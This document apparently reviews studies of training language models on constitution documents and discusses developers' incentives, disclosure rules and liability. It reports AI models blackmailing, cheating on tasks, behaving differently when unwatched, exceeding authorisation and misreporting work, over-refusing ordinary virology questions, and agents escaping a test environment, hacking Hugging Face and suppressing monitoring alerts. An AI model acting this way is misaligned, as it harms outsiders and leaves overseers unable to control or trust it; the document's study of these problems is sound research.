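Anthropic and Li's team added their documents after pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, from a team based mainly at the Swiss university EPFL, tests whether it is better to include such documents from the start of pretraining.

The researchers attached short comments, called reflections, to about 10 per cent of the documents in a pretraining collection. They chose every document that a classifier rated as harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. A language model given a constitution wrote each reflection in the first person, as the future assistant, and cited the relevant articles. The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and made up only about half a per cent of the training text.

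One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and others not at all. The researchers then gave all the models identical fine-tuning and presented them with dilemmas that had two options. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug.

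With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the early model chose the risky option about 4 points less often than the late one. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the gap was 19 points. The larger early model also chose the risky option 18 points less often than the model with no reflections, so adding reflections late had almost no effect on these choices. On hard questions about the constitution, the early model's lead over the late one grew from 7 points at the smaller scale to 14 at the larger.

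For resisting jailbreaks, though, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones at both model sizes. The researchers suspect that recent exposure strengthens a model's habit of refusing. Further training on chemistry texts weakened this resistance, raising the success rate of one set of direct harmful requests from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, regardless of how the model had been pretrained. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry samples prevented the increase. The early models' lead on values survived the chemistry training even without those examples.

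The reflections also affected what the assistant said about matters that fine-tuning never covered. When the researchers removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a given article of the constitution, the early model still cited it about a fifth as often as usual, while the ordinary model never cited it. But the early model lost most of its safety advantage in the dilemmas when the fine-tuning conversations used ordinary answers instead of the reflective voice of the pretraining comments. To keep that advantage, a company would have to coordinate two stages of training that may happen a year apart and involve several teams.

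The growth from 4 points to 19 is the study's most interesting result but also its least certain, because it comes from two model sizes and the researchers increased the parameters and the training text together. They did no reinforcement learning, and they measured which option each model assigned a higher probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. Anthropic's results also show that documents introduced late in training can greatly change a much larger model's behavior, at least on some tests. The evidence supports starting early to shape how a model prioritizes values, but it doesn't show that starting late is useless.

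### What later training leaves in place

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect of their documents would last through reinforcement learning. They took four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitution documents, and rewarded all four for harmless behaviour. The three trained on the documents did better than the fourth from start to finish. This is encouraging, but it was an easy test because the rewards favoured the conduct that the documents described. Most reinforcement learning at a large developer rewards finishing tasks, and a model can sometimes do that faster by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when the rewards encourage it.

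Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution in three ways, with documents, conversations and reinforcement learning, until it refused harmful requests even when they were rewritten as mathematics problems. They then rewarded both the constitution-trained models and the original model for answering such problems. After 60 steps of training, the original model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 8 per cent to 82 per cent, while the constitution-trained models had reached 60 per cent. After 120 steps, they had roughly caught up with the original. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution on other questions slowed the change, but they still reached 65 per cent.

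The constitution did affect how the models explained themselves. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the models trained on it first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example that a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary calculation. A model that knows the reasons for a rule may also be better at inventing exceptions to it.

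Some effects of training on a constitution remained after the models learned to cheat on programming tasks. They still cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks, which were unlike anything in the training that taught them to cheat.

Milder training can also wear the effect away, though it does not always. In a study that Baines and colleagues cite, Cho and colleagues wrote 394 million tokens of text based on Anthropic's constitution, counting each document both with and without a block of explicit reasoning. They trained 120-billion-parameter models on one version or the other, mixed with ordinary text. These models blackmailed about 18 points less often than one trained on ordinary text alone. The gap stayed nearly the same after fine-tuning on conversations and after training on mathematics problems. Scores on tests of general ability did not fall.

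Other gains disappeared after the fine-tuning, including better behaviour when a user pushed back, when two values conflicted, and when the model believed nobody was monitoring it. The documents seem to have changed the models' default behaviour more than their behaviour under pressure. Including the reasoning blocks made little lasting difference, which counts somewhat against the view that reasons are essential. The study also didn't include a model trained on the same content through conversations, so it can't show that documents were the best way to teach it.

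A smaller study found that the benefit faded quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. After further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, both models scored about 52 per cent. The first comparison was not fair, because the documents supplied 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers.

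The main promise of a constitution is that it will guide a model in situations its training examples don't cover. Baines and colleagues tested this by training models on documents that discussed all seven clauses of their trading charter and on fine-tuning examples that illustrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19 to 53 per cent in the 110-billion-parameter model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter model. The gain shrank when the team removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

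In a similar experiment with an invented programming language, the largest model initially followed rules about 75 per cent of the time when it had read them but seen no examples. Fine-tuning it on examples of other rules reduced this to 50 per cent.

### Checking the results

Anthropic developed the training methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, chose the tests, reported the scores, and sells the models. Its Claude models also wrote the training text. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that details specific to Anthropic may matter in ways they haven't documented. Many of the people who have examined these methods most closely also have links to the company, including one of Khursheed's co-authors. Baines's team and the EPFL researchers provide more independent evidence, but they used smaller models and simpler tasks than Anthropic did.

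Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the approach on another commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team wrote a document describing good traits, generated texts and conversations from it, and tested the model in situations unlike the training data. In one, the model acted as therapist to a client with delusions. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests. Training on the texts improved results on most of them, and combining the two methods often worked better than using either alone. General ability stayed about the same.

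Before the method worked, the team spent weeks on document training that either did nothing or badly damaged the model's abilities. In an early attempt to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague, it learned to ask for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Each training example was sensible, but together they taught the model always to ask. Many of the early documents had the same plot, in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right.

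The Google DeepMind team responded by having a language model search batches of the data for recurring patterns and count them. Like Anthropic, it concluded that the critique and rewriting stage matters most, and it advises developers on a budget to save their best model for that stage. Google DeepMind was also testing its own model and presents the work as an informal update, but its successes are more believable because it describes its failures too.

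A more basic problem is that Anthropic mainly compared models that had read the constitution documents with models that had read nothing extra. Perhaps any large collection of careful, well-written text would have helped. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) added the missing comparison in *Constitutional adapters*. They used nearly the same process to generate two collections of about 45 million tokens, one based on Claude's constitution and the other on a handbook about working carefully, with no moral content. They trained a small set of additional parameters on each collection and attached them to models with up to 8 billion parameters.

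The constitution text made the researchers' main 4-billion-parameter model better at resisting jailbreaks, although the text contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. It also almost stopped the model from leaking embarrassing information to get its way in a simulated office. The handbook text made the model easier to jailbreak, so careful writing can't explain the benefit, and the moral content must have mattered. When the researchers subtracted the handbook's effect from the constitution's, the model resisted jailbreaks even better, but its refusal rate on harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones was 10 to 18 percentage points higher.

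A model might also learn to recite a constitution without acting on it. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits they were supposed to have before they reliably showed them, and the model that switched to the cheapest crew still endorsed the charter while breaking it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, and took this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed it. But those models were trained on different amounts of constitution text, and training on more of it could improve memory and conduct separately.

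Anthropic found a similar problem in its own models, which answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Claude Opus 4.5 still did this. In one of the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the persona account is right, the model has learned a good character called Claude but doesn't always act as that character.

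Finally, a model may behave well because it recognises a test, a possibility that OpenAI also raised about its replication. Anthropic used models whose pretraining ended before it published the blackmail scenario, so they can't have read about it in pretraining. They could still notice that a situation looks staged. For example, it isn't very realistic for one email account to contain both a plan to replace the AI and proof of an engineer's affair. Google DeepMind added realism checks to one of its tests, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out. None of these studies shows how much of the improvement would remain if the models were sure that nobody was testing them.

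### Why OpenAI found less

The amount of text is unlikely to explain why OpenAI's replication of *Alignment Pretraining* found less benefit. The replication used 340 million tokens, roughly as many as Anthropic's largest collection and eight times as many as Li and colleagues needed.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's conclusions conflict more than their results do, partly because the companies made different comparisons. OpenAI compared training on good examples with training on bad examples or no documents, while Anthropic had no model trained on bad examples. Compared with no documents, OpenAI's good examples also reduced blackmail, the behavior measured by Anthropic's best-known figure.

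The documents also differed in content. OpenAI's fictional scenarios did not describe the model's own code of conduct. OpenAI lists training on such descriptions among the options it had yet to try. Training on Claude's principles may teach a model what is expected of it when it is called Claude, whereas a story about an AI called Astra reporting a security flaw may teach it something about Astra. Similarly, in a small study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that documents about animal welfare had more effect when they described AI assistants as caring about it.

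The training that followed the documents also differed. OpenAI left out safety training, while Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless conduct. In Li's experiments, documents and conversations together had a much larger effect than either alone. The difference in later training can't fully explain the results, because Anthropic cut blackmail to 19 per cent with only general conversations after the documents. But it probably explains some of the gap on tests where models worked as agents, since OpenAI's models had never practised the behaviour that the documents described.

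Reinforcement learning itself may weaken the effect. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sample answers that fitted both the charter and the cheapest price. Earlier training on documents about the charter made the model 34 points more likely to follow the charter afterwards. When they used reinforcement learning on the same kind of task, without written-out reasoning, the difference was only 8 points.

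These explanations could all be partly right, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time in a large model. A developer could do so by training three copies of a model, one on documents about its own constitution, one on documents about a constitution with opposite values, and one on documents about a handbook with no values, and then giving all three the same reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks. If the first two copies behaved alike and better than the third, the benefit would come from having thought about the subject, as OpenAI suspects. If the first two behaved in opposite ways, they would have learned the particular values in their documents.

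## Do companies have reason to curate for values?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have trained commercial models on text about how those models should behave, so companies have some reason to curate for values. The argument that this reason is too weak has four premises.

1. Much of the benefit of a well-behaved model goes to people who are not customers.
2. Values are harder to measure than capability.
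3. Curation for values costs capability, money or time.
4. Rivals who skip it gain.

If all four are true, a company will curate less for values than the public would want, even if its staff care a great deal about the model's character.

### Who gains from good conduct

Suppose a landlord asks an AI assistant to draft a letter threatening a tenant with an eviction that the law doesn't allow. If the assistant leaves out the threat, the tenant gains, but the landlord pays for the subscription and may switch to another assistant. The tenant's gain is an externality, the economists' term for an effect on people outside a transaction. Companies tend to spend too little on benefits to outsiders because nobody pays for them. If a data project costs $10 million, raises sales by $4 million and spares strangers $50 million of harm, it is well worth doing, but a company that counted only its own money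 would turn it down.

Much good conduct does benefit the customer, though. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release after internal tests. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. The model also didn't check back for further directions, according to Ray's (2026) *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, so OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales.

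A customer whose agent exceeds its instructions and misreports its work has good reason to cancel. The decision therefore shows that a company will hold back a model because of how it behaves towards users, but it is weaker evidence that a company would do the same because of how a model behaves towards people who don't use it.

One such stranger was Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026 after escaping from a closed test environment. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials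 admitted losing control of the company's agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

OpenAI had already paused the training of new models for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). Two weeks of its planned 2026 training spending comes to about $1.2 billion, though it could use the chips for other work during the pause. When harm to outsiders is this visible, the company bears part of the loss, but the tenant's letter would never make the news.

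These penalties don't favour better training text over other safety measures. According to Fortune, OpenAI responded by monitoring its agents more closely and isolating its test environments better. Both are sensible, but neither changes what a model learns to value. A company that mainly fears lawsuits will probably spend on containment first, because it works sooner and is easier to show to a judge.

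### Measuring character

An exam with 1,000 questions measures a score of around 50 per cent to within about three points. Serious misconduct is much rarer and harder to measure. To be 95 per cent sure that a model breaks into other people's computers in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a break-in, and the tasks must not look like tests to the model.

More common faults are easier to detect, as the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of a model. But such tests measure how the finished model behaves, not how much any particular text contributed to that behavior. Staff may also be tempted to train a model to pass a test that decides whether it ships. That can hide a problem instead of fixing it, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the blackmail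 test.

Customers know even less than developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) examined 13 companies and found that 12 published test results for their main model's capabilities. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence that their safeguards worked, but none gave enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. Because buyers can compare models' abilities more easily than their characters, a company earns less by improving a model's character than by improving its abilities. This is probably the strongest of the four premises.

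### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up to make a model better behaved. The studies in earlier sections give some idea of its size.

| Study | Change to the training text | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Tice: documents about well-behaved AIs | added about 1% | average score fell from 49 to 45, or to 47 when added late |
| OpenAI: documents from the same project | added 340 million tokens | about the same |
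| Cho: documents about a constitution | added under 394 million tokens | no fall |
| O'Brien and colleagues: biological threats, strict filter | removed 8–9% of documents | slightly lower on the MMLU exam |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine | removed 20% of tokens | loss rose by 0.03 on general questions and 0.44 on biology |
| Longpre: toxic pages, strictest filter | removed 39% of pages | question answering fell by 2.7% |

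Adding text looks cheap. OpenAI's 340 million tokens would be about 0.002 per cent of the 15 trillion that Meta used for its smallest Llama 3 model. Having a strong model write and then rewrite them all at $25 per million tokens would cost about $17,000. The main evidence that adding text reduces capability is the four-point fall in Tice's experiment, but it comes from one training run of each kind, and the fall was smaller when the documents were added late. The two studies of larger models added their documents after pretraining and found no clear loss of capability.

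Removing text does more harm to a model when more useful material goes with it. The filter for biological threats had a narrow target, added less than 1 per cent to the training compute and did little damage. Removing medical text made models much worse at biology. Anthropic considered filtering its pretraining data more broadly to keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It decided that a filter strong enough to work would probably remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be much less useful to scientists. These losses come from curating for safety, whereas a developer that wants better values can mostly add text instead of removing it.

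The table leaves out the cost of skilled people's time. Google DeepMind's team spent weeks on document training that had no effect or damaged the model, and seven scholars worked for about a year on the Islamic ethics data. A model can also become annoying to use, as in Lowet and Kurzeja's experiment, where the version that best resisted jailbreaks also refused more harmless requests.

Even so, the possible savings far exceed the cost of the text. If such documents cut the chance of another two-week pause by one percentage point, they would be worth about $12 million to OpenAI, or roughly 700 times their $17,000 cost. But it is unclear whether they would reduce that chance. In OpenAI's trial, the documents made no significant difference to average scores on the agent tests, which most resemble the Hugging Face attack. Doubt about whether curation for values works may therefore deter companies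 more than its cost does.

### Rivals

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had repeated that its safeguards were strong enough for it to continue at its usual pace. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that this difference could put the two companies on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. A company that stops to fix its model gives its rivals time, so the premise about competition is true of pauses and cancelled releases.

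It is much less true of training text. A rival that skips the documents saves a small team some weeks of work and, for a set as large as OpenAI's, about $17,000, but it runs a greater risk of having to cancel a release. Competition is more likely to affect what a company does after a bad test result. A company with looser standards can release a model that a stricter one would shelve, and customers may not find out for months. The Milwaukee Sun reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both joined a call for slower AI development in September. This is consistent with a belief that slowing down alone is expensive, but joining the call is also good publicity.

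### Values that suit the company

A company may also have plenty of reason to shape its model's values, but towards the wrong ones. At least eight states had sued OpenAI before California did. According to Boone, they say ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving the model. If the states are right, part of the problem is that the model learned to please people. Users often reward that in the short run, so a company that selects for their approval could make the problem worse.

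A model's caution can also benefit the company at the user's expense. A needless refusal rarely leads to a lawsuit, but a single harmful answer might. A cautious legal department might therefore prefer the refusal-trained model in Lee and colleagues' study, which refused more than half of ordinary virology questions, to a more useful model that occasionally answers something it shouldn't.

Two of the models in *Model Spec Midtraining* were trained on identical conversations about cheese but ended up with different values, because they had first been trained on different documents. A company could use the same method to make its model favour its products or oppose a law the company dislikes. This favouritism would be hard to spot, because anyone who checked only the conversations would find nothing wrong. It would also be cheap, because adding text costs little. The public therefore has an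 interest in which values a company selects for, as well as in whether it selects at all.

### What developers disclose

System cards give little detail about how developers choose their training data. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 lists broad types of sources but gives no quantities. Some developers, including OpenAI in its card for the gpt-oss models, mention removing harmful text, but O'Brien and colleagues found none that explained how. Stanford HAI, a research institute, also notes that Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 after a long delay and that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

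The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses more specific questions. Wan and colleagues scored each company on 100 questions, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The score fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new questions and only nine unchanged. But some companies also withheld information they had previously disclosed. Companies earned 31 per cent of the points available for explaining how they acquired their data and 15 per cent of those for describing its size, make-up and availability. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3 of the 34 points for the data, compute and other resources behind their models. The index covers the main models of May 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

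The companies were much more open about what they want their models to do, earning 67 per cent of the points on that subject. Anthropic earned all of them. No question directly covers whether a company selects text for values. One covers the purpose of synthetic data, but only for the five largest sources. A few hundred million tokens of documents about a constitution would probably not be among the five largest at a company that generates trillions of tokens of mathematics and code, even if those documents influenced the model's character more than anything else in the data.

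The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. In the official template, developers list the main public datasets, the most heavily scraped web domains, any use of customers' data or synthetic text, and the steps they took to respect copyright and remove illegal content. They report the amount of text as one of three ranges. The middle range, from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, would include both GPT-3 and Olmo 3, although Olmo 3 was trained on about twenty times as much text. The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders, and developers can complete it without saying what character they wanted the model to learn from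 the text.

California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover matters such as the data's sources, any copyrighted or personal material, and the use of synthetic data. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or modified the data and why, which comes closer to addressing values than anything in the European template. But a developer could answer "to improve quality and safety" and reveal nothing. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give away trade secrets.

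A disclosure that covered values could be short. It would state the standard the developer was aiming for, how much text it wrote or selected to teach that standard, when in training it used the text, and how a model trained without that text behaved. Anthropic voluntarily published much of this in *Teaching Claude Why*, which is far more informative than the company's system card.

### The reasons for secrecy

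Developers give competition, litigation and security as their main reasons for keeping their data secret. Competition is a serious reason to keep quality filters secret, since a good filter can save a large part of a training run and a rival could copy it. It is a weaker reason to keep text about values secret. If a rival copied that text and its models behaved better, the public would gain, and the first company would lose only any advantage it had from its reputation for better-behaved models.

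Wan and colleagues also attribute developers' silence about their training data to the copyright suits against them. After Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, lawyers would likely advise a company against publishing a list of the books it trained on. But this legal risk doesn't apply to documents that a company's own models wrote about its constitution.

Publishing a filter's exact rules could help someone slip harmful text past it, so security is a good reason to keep them secret. It is a poor reason to withhold the filter's purpose or how much it removes. Anthropic and Google cite security when they decline to answer some of the index's questions, yet both describe how they protect their models from theft.

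IBM earned every point for data in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so secrecy about data is at least partly a choice. IBM also disclosed that its Granite 3 model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. Its model is small and it sells to businesses, so it may have less to hide and more customers who ask for this information. In the index, companies selling mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for openness about the resources behind their models.

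### Liability, audits and shared data

Liability makes a company pay for harm to outsiders. The company in the example would go ahead with the $10 million project if it otherwise expected to pay for more than 12 per cent of the $50 million harm, because avoiding that payment would save it more than the $6 million it couldn't recover through sales. Nobody would have to measure the model's values in advance, and the company could choose the cheapest remedy.

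The main problem with liability is that it can penalize companies for being honest about incidents. Boone reports that California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. In the complaint, California also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators the details of other incidents. A company could conclude that it should investigate less and write less down. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report incidents, or by lowering damages for those that report promptly. It would still be very hard to prove that a particular choice of training text caused a particular harm, so courts are more likely to look at monitors and test environments.

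An outside auditor could examine the data in confidence, which would address most of the objections about competition and copyright. The auditor would have to train models with and without the text in question, because text that looks harmless to a reader can still shift a model's values. At the chip prices used earlier, a run the size of Tice's costs about $40,000, so a pair would cost about $80,000. A large company could easily afford that, but results from small models may not hold for large ones. Auditors whom the company chooses and pays may also be reluctant to report bad news.

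Shared open datasets would help directly with the externality. If good text about values mostly benefits people who never pay for it, governments or charities could fund it once and let every developer use it. Researchers could inspect it, and small companies would get data they couldn't afford to make. The danger is that sharing data could make models too similar. Commercial models already give more similar answers about values than people in different countries do, and a mistake or hidden political slant in a common dataset would spread to every model trained on it.

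Shared text may also work less well than text written for one model. When OpenAI used Tice's shared documents, they had little effect except on questions similar to the documents. Anthropic got better results with text about Claude's own principles, which another company couldn't use without rewriting. A public project might do more good by sharing instructions for generating and checking such documents, which each developer could apply to its own published standard.
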